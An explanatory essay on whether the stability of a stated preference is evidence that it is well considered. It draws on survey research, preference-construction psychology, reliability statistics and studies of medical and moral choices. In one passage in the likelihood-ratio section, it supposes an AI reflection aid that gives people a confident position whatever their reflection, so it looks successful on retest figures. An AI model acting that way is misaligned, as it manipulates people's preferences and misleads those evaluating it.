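# Stability over time as evidence that a preference is well considered

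## What is a considered preference, and why would stability be a sign of one?

A preference is stable over time if the person who states it today would state it again later. The usual way to check is to ask the same question twice. Suppose a survey asks a woman in March whether her city should spend a spare million on a bus line or on its parks, and she picks the bus line. In April she is asked again in the same words and gives the same answer. Her matching answers may suggest, but don't prove, that she has a real view, that she has thought about it, and that the city council could reasonably act on it.

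The second answer is some evidence for that, because if she had picked between the two options at random each time, her answers would have matched only half the time. But she may have repeated herself because she remembered what she said in March, or because the bus line came first in the list on both occasions. A different answer in April would also have been hard to interpret, since she might never have had a view, or she might have spent the month thinking and found a better one. How much a repeated answer should raise anyone's confidence that a preference is well considered depends first on what "considered" means.

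### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. Liking buses is not a preference in this sense, because it doesn't compare buses with anything. In *Constructing Preferences*, Hausman (2012) uses a stricter definition, treating a preference as a *total* comparative evaluation, which takes in everything that counts for or against each option. Forming one is hard because the person has to identify the alternatives and their properties, trace how each action would lead to its outcomes, judge how probable those outcomes are and weigh them. Hausman concludes that preferences, like judgments, are open to rational scrutiny and are more than matters of taste.

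A considered preference is one that a person has formed by weighing the reasons and experience that matter to them, and would stand by on further reflection. A retest doesn't directly measure how the woman formed her preference or whether she would keep it if she thought more. It records what she says a month later, and she may not have thought about the buses at all in between.

Philosophers have a more demanding version. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Richard Arneson's account of "ideally considered preferences", the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. It also notes that there seems to be no easy way to work these out from someone's actual preferences and circumstances. This probably explains much of the appeal of stability, which anyone can check by asking the same question twice.

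An answer can also reflect a constructed preference or a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most answers to opinion surveys are formed this way. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. The term goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that Americans' answers to the same policy questions shifted from one interview to the next. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (Pierce and Rose, 1974) disputes his reading. It uses interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960 to reject the thesis that only 20 to 30 per cent of the public had true attitudes, arguing in part that a person can hold an attitude and still vary in how they express it.

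A preference can be both constructed and considered. Someone who meets a question for the first time, thinks hard about it for an hour and reaches a view that she keeps for life has a preference of this kind. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011), in *Values and preferences*, explain that "constructed" can mean either that a preference changes with the context or that the person calculates it while choosing. Any preference reached by weighing reasons was constructed in the second sense, and there is nothing wrong with that. Sensitivity to context is the worrying kind of construction, though Warren and colleagues contend that every preference has some of it. If they are right, how considered a preference is must be a matter of degree, which depends on how much the answer changes with things the person would not accept as reasons, such as the order of a list.

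### Making up a preference while answering

*The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, makes the best-known case that preferences are constructed. Slovic argues that people build their preferences on the spot instead of reading them off a "master list", at least when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which he takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that people's values exist as body temperature does, and that people report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. Another calls them as they are, which represents the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which represents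 Slovic's view that people form preferences in the act of choosing.

His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which two equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce opposite answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one such experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets, in chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24;
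- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players chose each one about half the time. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% priced the one with the big prize higher. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the other one higher.

Slovic's explanation is that people approach the two tasks differently. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible losses, but the adjustment is imprecise, so the price stays close to where it started. Someone choosing pays more attention to the probabilities. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with experiments that used real incentives and were designed with thirteen possible artefacts in mind, but the reversals still occurred.

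They also occur outside gambling. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper programme that saved fewer. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Judging by their figures, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which programme these people preferred, independently of how the researchers asked.

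Reversals are inconsistencies between methods, while a retest looks for inconsistencies between dates. A player could choose the safer bet on both Monday and Friday, and put the higher price on the riskier bet on both days as well. Each answer would pass a retest, even though the two contradict each other. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects did persist in this pattern, to the point where the experimenters could have turned them into "money pumps", people who keep handing over money without ever playing a gamble. Asking again in the same words makes people construct their preference in the same way from the same starting point, so it is no surprise if they give the same answer.

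Preference reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can become consistent. But this does not show whether they had found out what they wanted or had only learned to avoid the penalties.

Slovic thinks that constructed preferences can still have value. People can construct them well or badly, and in his view "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) similarly argues that measuring a preference is more like architecture than archaeology and needs a building code. If so, anyone who helps construct a preference is partly responsible for the result. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on doctors who ask patients to choose their own treatment. If patients form their preferences while the doctor informs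 them and frames the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences, and MacLean thinks the doctor should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

### Can a constructed preference last?

If people construct their preferences while answering a question, one might expect those preferences to vanish soon afterwards, and a preference that lasted would then look like one they had all along. In 2008, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued that people have lasting preferences of this kind, which he called *inherent*, as well as constructed ones. He thought that researchers had overstated construction, often by choosing methods that made the effects likely to appear. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) quotes his description of inherent preferences as dispositions that "reside within a person over an extended period, even before being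 tested". On this view, how much someone will like liquorice is largely settled before they first taste it.

Bettman, Luce and Payne replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that stable preferences had always been compatible with theories of construction, and that Simonson's notion of the inherent was unclear. They would rather study the conditions under which preferences become stable. The textbook statement of the constructive view was largely their own *Constructive consumer choice processes* (1998), which called consumer choice "inherently constructive". As Kivetz and colleagues pointed out, it also allowed that people have firm and stable preferences for some objects. Hoeffler and Ariely had already sketched a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), in which people construct their preferences when a domain is new to them, and those preferences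 then settle.

Kivetz and colleagues think that both sides are partly right, and they borrow a formula from Tversky and Simonson to show how the two could fit together:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

Here V is how attractive option x looks in a set of options S, v(x) is the part that comes from the person, g(x, S) is the part that the context adds, and θ is the weight of the context. If a person is asked the same question twice and θ is small, the answers will agree because v has not changed, but they will also agree if θ is large and S is identical both times. A retest with the same options in the same setting therefore cannot distinguish a small θ from a large one, which is also the problem with the casino bets.

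Simonson's side doesn't support inferring that a preference is considered because it is stable, either. Kivetz and colleagues give the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate but has a disposition towards sweet things, and who prefers chocolate to broccoli as soon as she has tried both. That preference will be very stable, even though she hasn't weighed anything. Inherent preferences also don't have to be stable. In his rejoinder, *Regarding inherent preferences*, Simonson (2008) says that context can mask them and that they are likely to evolve while still dormant. The two camps disagree about where stable preferences come from, but neither gives a reason to think that stable preferences are always considered.

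A preference can come to last in several ways. *Consolidation* is the good case, in which the preference becomes stable because the person has worked out what their own reasons support. In *entrenchment*, the preference comes to resist change, including change that good reasons would call for. In *anchoring*, an early number, option or suggestion pulls later answers towards itself, whatever its merit, as the size of the prize did with the gamblers' prices. In *lock-in*, a preference persists because earlier choices, or continued use of a system, make the alternatives harder to see or reach. If the woman in the survey sells her car after the bus line opens, she may go on preferring the bus only because she no longer has the car. People can also come to prefer whatever is available to them, which philosophers call *adaptive preference*.

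Even consolidation is complicated, because a person's reasons may not support exactly one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in someone's preferences that can close in only one way, given more knowledge or reflection, from gaps that can close in several. If the woman's gap is of the second kind, she could think honestly about buses and parks, choose either one and keep that preference. It would be considered and stable, even though slightly different thinking would have led her to the opposite preference.

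A lasting preference is also not obviously a better one. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) ask whether it would be desirable for constructed preferences to persist, since a preference built for one decision would then constrain later ones. Some constructed preferences do seem to persist. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* describes two experiments on decoys, options that are clearly worse than one of the alternatives and so make that alternative look good. The decoys changed how much weight people learned to put on the options' attributes, and this effect carried over into a later choice.

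### Stability as a likelihood ratio

All of this fits into one line of probability theory. Write "stable" for the event that the person gives the same answer at the second asking. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the preference is considered, given that it is stable = prior odds × P(stable | considered) / P(stable | not considered)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely a repeated answer is if the person's preference is considered than if it is not. The top and bottom of the fraction matter equally, though people who argue from stability tend to focus on the top, reasoning that a considered preference ought to last. If unconsidered preferences last equally well, the ratio is 1 and the second answer is no evidence that the preference is considered, however reliably people repeat their answers.

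In an example with invented numbers, half of the people in a survey have a considered preference about the bus line. These people repeat their answer with probability 0.9. The others repeat theirs with probability 0.6, a little above a coin toss, because some of them remember their first answer or respond to the same cue. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a stable answer raises the chance that the preference is considered only from 50% to 60%. A changed answer is stronger evidence in the other direction. Its probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, so the chance falls to 20%. If only one in five people had a considered preference to begin with, a stable answer would raise the chance from 20% to about 27%, and the preference would still probably not be considered.

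Asking more often helps only under the strong assumption that the retests are independent of one another, given whether the preference is considered. Three matching retests would then raise the probability that it is considered from 50% to 77%. But if someone repeats her first answer each time because she remembers it, the later retests add very little.

Suppose everyone talks the question over with a reflection aid before they are first asked for their preference. A reflection aid is a tool, here usually a conversational AI, meant to help people work out what they want without choosing for them. Suppose also that this one leaves people with a clear position and a tidy argument for it whether or not they have weighed anything, so that unconsidered preferences now last with probability 0.85. The ratio drops to 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and a stable preference has a 51% chance of being considered.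 Even if the aid also made every considered preference perfectly stable, that chance would rise only to 54%.

From outside, this assistant would look like a success, because the share of people who give the same answer twice would rise from 75% to 87.5%. But a different assistant could produce the same rise by helping people to think. Suppose it left both of the original probabilities unchanged, but raised the share of people who had a considered preference by the first asking from half to about 92%. Agreement between the two askings would again be 87.5%, but a stable preference would now have a 94% chance of being considered. The retest figure alone therefore cannot show which assistant people have been using. To tell, one has to know both probabilities and what each becomes once people have reflected with an assistant.

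## How is the stability of a preference measured?

To estimate those two probabilities, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a stable answer. Several measures are in common use, and they can give different results for the same data.

The simplest measure is *retest agreement*, the share of repeated questions on which a person gives the same answer both times. Jenke and King (2026) measured it in 53 online surveys in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*. In most of them, people chose between two options, such as invented candidates with different attributes, and were given the same choice again a few questions later. On average, 23% changed their answer, so retest agreement was 77%. If everyone had chosen at random between two options, it would have been 50%.

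Chance agreement is higher when one option is much more popular than the other. Suppose 90% of a town picks the bus line each time, and nobody's answer in April has anything to do with their answer in March. Then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of people will still match. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if everyone repeats their answer and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. If 85% of people give the same answer both times, kappa is 0.70 in a town evenly divided over buses, but only 0.17 in a town where 90% favor them.

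Kappa can also understate stability. Suppose everyone in that second town has the same real preference for the bus and picks it nine times out of ten. Agreement is 82%, but kappa is zero. Kappa is high only when people's answers distinguish them from one another.

The *retest correlation* is the correlation between people's answers on two dates. It is high when the people who were keenest on taking the bus in March are still the keenest in April, even if everyone has become less keen. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) gives an example from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The financial crisis happened during this period, and the share with "hardly any" confidence in the people running banks rose from 15% to 23% and then to 42%. Going by the counts in the paper's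 table, only a little over half of respondents gave the same answer from one interview to the next, and about 30% gave the same answer all three times. But people mostly kept their places in the order from most to least confident, and the correlation between one interview and the next averaged 0.72 after a correction for error.

A steady group average can hide a lot of individual change. If 60 people out of 100 choose the bus in March and 60 choose it in April, nobody may have switched, or 40 people may have, 20 in each direction. Something close to the second case happened in the American election surveys of 1956 to 1960, which Philip Converse used for his work on non-attitudes. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports that the correlations between people's answers two years apart were only 0.3 to 0.5, while the overall split of opinion hardly changed.

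### A weak preference looks unstable

Suppose someone leans towards option A and picks it 75% of the time, with each answer independent of the last. She gives the same answer twice if she picks A both times or B both times, and the probability of that is

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625

If someone chooses between A and B twice, and each time independently picks A with probability p, she switches with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 75%, she makes the same choice both times only 62.5% of the time, which is closer to the 50% expected from coin tosses than to 100%.

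| How often she picks A | How often she agrees with herself |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

People do seem to choose this way, at least when little is at stake. In one experiment, Jenke and King told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one for them, and asked how they would vote for four separate offices. The best strategy was to vote for A every time, but 45% of respondents didn't. A bad vote in a hypothetical election has no consequences, so this isn't much of a guide to how people choose a house. It does show that a person can know which option is more likely to suit them and still give varying answers.

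An average switching rate also gives little information about who is switching. If everyone picked their favoured option about 87% of the time, 23% of people would switch between two askings. The same 23% would switch if 54% of people always gave the same answer and the other 46% tossed a coin each time, even though everyone in the first population has a preference and nearly half of the second has none. If the two options are equally popular, a third asking doesn't distinguish the populations either, because 65.5% of people in each would give the same answer all three times. The percentages first differ at the fourth asking, when 57% of the first population and 60% of the second would have given the same answer every time, and a researcher would need a large sample to detect that difference.

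### Separating error from change

If people are asked about a preference only twice, a correlation of 0.6 between their first and second answers might mean that their preferences stayed the same and the survey measured them badly, or that the survey measured them perfectly and their preferences changed. Zaller and Feldman note that data from two points in time cannot distinguish systematic change from random fluctuation.

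The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third asking can separate them, under some assumptions. His method estimates two quantities. *Reliability* is the share of variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, not measurement error. *True stability* is the correlation between people's underlying preferences at two times, after measurement error is removed. Error weakens an observed correlation at both ends, by the square root of the reliability each time, so altogether it multiplies the correlation by the reliability. If s12 is true stability between the first and second askings, and s23 between the second and third, the three observed correlations are

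r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

and dividing r12 by the reliability then gives s12.

Error lowers the correlation between answers by the same amount whether the askings are a month or a year apart, while the effect of real change builds up over time. Suppose the correlations between adjacent answers, r12 and r23, are both 0.6. If all the disagreement came from error, r13 would also be 0.6. If it all came from real change, r13 would fall to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An observed r13 of 0.5 lies between these values and gives a reliability of 0.36/0.5 = 0.72 and a true stability between adjacent askings of 0.6/0.72, or about 0.83. Error therefore accounts for most of the apparent change in people's answers, and real change for the rest.

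| r13, if r12 = r23 = 0.6 | Reliability | True stability between adjacent askings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Hout and Hastings applied the method to 265 items from the General Social Survey. The median reliability was 0.92 for factual questions, 0.66 for attitudes and 0.49 for beliefs about race. Most beliefs and values were more stable than they were reliable, and few had a true stability below 0.80. As a check, they estimated true stability for facts that cannot change, such as month of birth, and the result was close to the expected value of 1.

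### What breaks the three-wave method

In the table above, raising r13 from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers estimated reliability from 0.80 to 0.65, and an ordinary sample can easily be off by that much. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (the "simplex" is this model) reports that the estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when true stability is low, and that small violations of the assumption about how preferences change can bias them badly.

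The formula depends on the assumption that the first preference affects the third only through the second. This fails if people tend to return to where they started. Hout and Hastings suspect that this happened with employment during the recession, because people who had a job in 2006 and had lost it by 2008 were probably more likely to be working in 2010 than people who had been out of work all along. Such returns raise r13, which makes the formula count real change as error.

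The estimate can also fail badly when the subject of a question changes between interviews. One item asked how much confidence people had in those running the executive branch of the federal government. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the second and third interviews, so the question was then about different people, and the answers from 2006 and 2010 were almost uncorrelated. Dividing by that near-zero correlation produced a reliability of 10.0, which is easier to recognize as an error than most because reliability cannot exceed 1.

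The method also assumes that answers are equally reliable each time the question is asked. If they aren't, the formula gives the reliability of the middle set of answers, and the stability estimates are inaccurate.

Finally, the errors at different askings must be independent of one another, and memory can violate this assumption. If people's preferences never change and the question has a reliability of only 0.5, all three correlations should be 0.5. But if people partly remember their last answer, though not the one before, so that errors in adjacent askings correlate at 0.2, r12 and r23 rise to 0.6 while r13 stays at 0.5. These are the same figures as in the worked example, so the formula would again report a reliability of 0.72 and a true stability of 0.83, when the correct values are 0.5 and 1. A researcher could not detect this mistake from the three correlations alone.

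### Converse, Achen and the meaning of "error"

Even when all the assumptions hold, the method can't show where the error comes from. Political scientists have argued about the source of the error since Converse's 1964 paper.

Smith gives two reasons why Converse did not attribute the low correlations in the election surveys to real changes of mind. First, the totals had barely moved, so thousands of people changing their minds in one direction would have had to be offset by thousands changing in the other. Second, the correlations over four years were typically as high as those over two, but they would be expected to fall over time if people's opinions were drifting. Converse proposed instead that the public consisted of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one answering at random.

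Converse could test this "black-and-white" model. If it was right, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 belonged to the random group, and their answers in 1958 would not predict their answers in 1960. For a question on the role of government in housing and electric power, the model predicted the correlations almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse allowed for a small third group who had really changed their minds. At the extreme, his reading implied that up to 80% of people had no real position on an issue.

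In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalyzed the same panel with a model that allowed for vague questions and response categories. He concluded that this vagueness, rather than any fault in the respondents, explained nearly all the inconsistency.

A high estimate of true stability is consistent with both Achen's view that preferences are stable but poorly measured and Converse's view that many people have no preference. Suppose 40% of people have fixed opinions, divided evenly between the two sides, and the other 60% toss a coin each time they are asked. The correlation between any two askings is then 0.4, however far apart they are. When all three correlations are 0.4, Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.4 and a true stability of exactly 1. These estimates would be interpreted as perfectly stable preferences measured by a poor questionnaire, even though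 most people in this example have no preference.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same broad issue and concluded that the apparent instability of preferences came from measurement error in single questions. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, found the same pattern on a smaller scale. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation over time rose from 0.43 for a single economic question to 0.61 for an average of four. However, Freeder, Lenz and Turney point out that averaging reduces random noise from any source, including noise in the opinions themselves. They avoided three-wave models for the same reason.

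Freeder and colleagues reasoned that if bad questions caused the instability, everyone who faced the same questions should waver about equally. They sorted respondents by whether they could correctly place the presidential candidates relative to each other on four issues. The correlation between respondents' own positions in 1972 and 1976 was 0.88 among those who got all four right in both interviews and 0.36 among those who got none right. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They don't claim to know the direction of causation. Some people learn the parties' positions because they care about an issue, and others take their position from the party.

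Jenke and King tested whether better question wording reduces switching. They rewrote four items from the 2008 American National Election Study according to current best practice and gave the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups. None of the rewrites significantly changed the rate of switching. They also estimated switching in a 1948 survey at 11% to 33%, and the midpoint, 22%, is close to their own figure of 23%. Decades of improvement in question writing seem to have made little difference.

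These results are hard to reconcile with Achen's view that the questions cause unstable answers, at least for questions written as carefully as these. But Jenke and King don't agree with Converse either. They argue that people with real preferences still answer with considerable randomness, which they call "intrinsic human stochasticity". They also quote Zaller and Feldman's complaint that measurement error was "essentially an alternative name for 'unexplained variance'". One could say much the same of intrinsic stochasticity. Jenke and King acknowledge that lasting dispositions and judgments made up on the spot can look the same to an observer.

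The dispute continues. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* analysed panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and found a "surprising degree of preference stability" among both more and less sophisticated people. But it too measured stability after correcting for error, so if someone answered at random, the changes in their answers would mostly be counted as error.

Part of the trouble is that both sides need a sharp line between having an attitude and not having one. Smith thought there was a continuum, and that it was never clear how empty an answer had to be to count as a non-attitude. He also cites evidence that doesn't depend on retests. In a 1978 survey, 4.7% of people asked to place themselves between liberal and conservative said they didn't know. When "don't know" was an explicit option, 22.4% chose it. Some people who give an answer would evidently have been happy not to, and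 offering them that option costs less than running a panel.

### When to ask again

If the second question comes too soon, people may remember what they said. If it comes too late, their circumstances may have changed.

Some people can still remember an early answer at the end of a questionnaire. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) asked people at the end of a web survey to reproduce their answer to a question from about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. About 60% could, an estimated 17% through memory. A one-minute grammar task added to interfere with memory made no difference.

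After four months the effect of memory is much smaller. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023), members of a German panel tried to recall answers they had given on an 11-point scale. They said they remembered about 31% of the time, and were right in 34% of those cases. When they said they didn't remember and had to guess, they were right in 27%. People who don't remember can still match their old answer by luck or because their opinion hasn't changed, so the seven-point difference is a rough estimate of what memory contributes. Applied to the 31% of answers people said they remembered, it comes to about 2% of all answers.

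Participants in both studies were told to try to remember their earlier answers, which doesn't happen in an ordinary retest. Someone may be able to recall an answer and still think the question through again. Rettig and Struminskaya cite an experiment by McKelvie (1992) in which telling people about three weeks later to use or ignore their earlier answers had a negligible effect on how consistent their answers were.

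How long to wait also depends on how easily people remember the question. Jenke and King could repeat theirs within minutes because one pair of invented candidates looks much like another. They borrowed the design from Clayton and colleagues (2025), who gave it to 9,472 people, none of whom mentioned seeing a question twice. A plain question about a bus line is easier to remember, so it needs a longer gap. But in that time the council may publish the cost of the line, or the woman may change jobs, and a new answer in April could then be a sensible response to the change. It helps to ask at the second interview whether anything relevant has happened.

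The order of the options should change each time the question is asked, even if the wording stays the same. Someone who always picks the first of two options will agree with herself 100% of the time if the order is fixed, but only 50% of the time if a computer shuffles it. A researcher can learn more by shuffling the order for a random half of the sample. If agreement is 80% with a fixed order and 70% with a shuffled one, then ten points of the apparent stability came from the fixed order. In terms of Kivetz and colleagues' formula, shuffling varies one part of the context, so researchers don't mistake its effect for part of the person.

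Preferences can also look more stable than they are because people drop out between interviews. Those who come back may be more conscientious or more interested in the subject, and so more consistent. Suppose 1,000 people answer in March, 700 return in April, and 80% of the 700 repeat their answer. If all 300 who left would also have repeated theirs, the true figure is 86%. If none would have, it is 56%. Jenke and King's wide range for 1948 comes from bounds like these, which they preferred to assuming that people had dropped out at random. Researchers more often report the figure for those who stayed. Almost nobody drops out when both questions are asked in one sitting, which is the main advantage of Jenke and King's design, but asking this way can't show whether a preference lasts for a month.

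### The same answer for different reasons

All of these measures rely on a person's answers, which can stay the same after she changes her mind about what matters, and can change when she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

Suppose the woman in the survey compares the bus line and the parks on three factors. The bus is better by 2 points for commuting and by 2 for air quality, and worse by 1 for places where children can play. In March she gives these factors weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The bus comes out ahead by

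0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4

By April she has found a job near home and read about pollution, and her weights are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The bus is still ahead by 1.4, so she gives the same answer, and a retest would show no change. Then the council announces that the buses will run on diesel, so the bus line now scores 1 point lower than the parks on air quality. She now prefers the parks by 0.7, although with her March weights she would still have preferred the bus by 1.1.

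The opposite case follows from a standard model of choice, in which the log of the odds of picking the bus equals its lead over the parks:

ln(P(bus) / P(parks)) = sum of weight × difference on each factor

A lead of 1.1 corresponds to odds of about three to one. So if her weights had not changed since March, she would choose the diesel bus 75% of the time, and two of her choices would match only 62.5% of the time.

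To measure how much weight a person gives each consideration, a researcher has to ask about many pairs of options that differ in different ways, then estimate the weights separately for each date and compare them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this for choices about which patient should receive a kidney, and also counted repeated answers. They found that some people were stable on one measure but not the other. Estimated weights contain error, especially when they rest on a few dozen choices. A researcher can check for this by splitting the choices from a single sitting in half and estimating the weights from each half. If the halves differ as much as two dates do, the difference between the dates is no evidence that the person's priorities have changed.

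## How stable are people's preferences, and what does instability show?

No single rate describes how often people change their answers. The same people, in the same sitting, can be almost perfectly consistent on one question and waver on the next. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because researchers wait different lengths of time before asking again, repeat the question a different number of times, and define a change differently.

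### Treatment at the end of life

An advance directive records which treatments a person would want if she later became too ill to say, so it guides doctors well only if she would still want the same things by then. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that followed such preferences over time. Only 24 gave enough data to calculate a percentage, and in 17 of those, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people changed their preferences less than older people who weren't seriously ill, perhaps because the question was less hypothetical for them. Preferences to forgo a treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive one. The reviewers gave no overall average because the studies differed too much in their methods, intervals and definitions of stability.

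In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In 10 of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Murali and colleagues advise doctors to prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on what patients wrote down earlier.

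Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definition. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes her answer at any point in a study, so the more often researchers ask, the more patients will count as unstable, even if nobody changes her mind. If a person gives her favoured answer with probability p each time, independently of her other answers, the chance that she changes at least once in n askings is

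1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of askings | p = 95% | p = 90% | p = 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 48% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% | 59% |
| 7 | 30% | 52% | 79% |

In the column for 90%, the figure rises by about 7 percentage points each extra time people are asked. Murali and colleagues found the same slope across the 15 better studies in their review, where each extra asking went with about 7 more patients in every hundred changing their preference. With so few studies, the match may be a coincidence. But the length of follow-up made no detectable difference, and it should have if preferences were drifting. The effect of extra askings fits steady preferences, reported with some randomness, at least as well as it fits the reviewers' interpretation that preferences are highly dynamic.

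A smaller study shows the same pattern within one group. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues interviewed 104 patients whose oncologists expected them to live for six months at most. After one month, 81% had the same preference. Over up to three months of follow-up, 68% never changed their preference, and the changes had no consistent direction. People who gave their usual answer nine times out of ten would produce similar figures, with 82% giving the same answer both times if asked twice and 66% giving the same answer every time if asked four times.

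### Risk and money

Psychologists and economists measure people's willingness to take risks mainly by asking them about it or by watching them choose between gambles and do similar tasks for real money. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults and retested 109 of the adults six months later. A general factor extracted from people's self-descriptions was highly stable. Results on the behavioural tasks were much less stable and correlated only weakly with the self-descriptions.

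Researchers might have concluded that people have a settled attitude to risk if they had used only the self-descriptions, and that people have none if they had used only the tasks. We would expect the tasks to be noisier even if both methods measured the same thing, because a task records a few minutes of choices among unfamiliar gambles, while someone describing herself can draw on years of remembered decisions. But the weak correlation between the two raises the possibility that they measure different things. A person could think of herself as cautious for decades without this having much effect on what she does.

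Retests of willingness to pay, such as Brouwer's *Constructed preference stability* (2012), are also hard to interpret because the answers are usually amounts of money. Someone who offers $20 one month and $22 the next has not obviously changed her mind. Whether she counts as stable depends on how much difference the researcher allows, so there is no single percentage to compare with the figures for medical treatment.

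### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two studies of kidney allocation give more detail because the same people faced the same choices many times. Participants saw descriptions of two invented patients and decided which should get the only available kidney.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 19 people in one experiment and 52 in a larger one. In the larger experiment, the patients differed in how many years of life they would gain, how many elderly people depended on them, how long they had waited, how much they could work afterwards and how overweight they were. Six pairs of patients were repeated, with the patients' left and right positions swapped and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to notice. Almost everyone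 agreed about who should get the kidney in three of these pairs, and people disagreed about the other three.

In the larger experiment, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the contested ones. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six pairs. These percentages are somewhat higher than retest agreement would be, because someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer both times in only 76% of pairs of askings. Allowing for how much people varied, average retest agreement would be nearer 80%, close to the 77% that Jenke and King found for choices between invented candidates.

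Boerstler and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Slips of the mouse seemed an unlikely cause, since a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste also seemed unlikely, because on one contested pair people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). The number of features to compare could not explain it alone either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, like the contested pairs, and people were 99% consistent on it.

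The closeness of the decision did predict instability. The researchers estimated from each person's choices how much weight she gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were by her own standards. On the contested pairs, answers were less stable when this gap was smaller, with a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. But when they applied the same procedure to answers generated by a fixed artificial rule with no randomness, the models still agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the disagreement within a person could therefore have come from estimating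 each model from 60 choices. The rest could have come from changes in people's priorities, or from some randomness in their answers while their priorities stayed the same.

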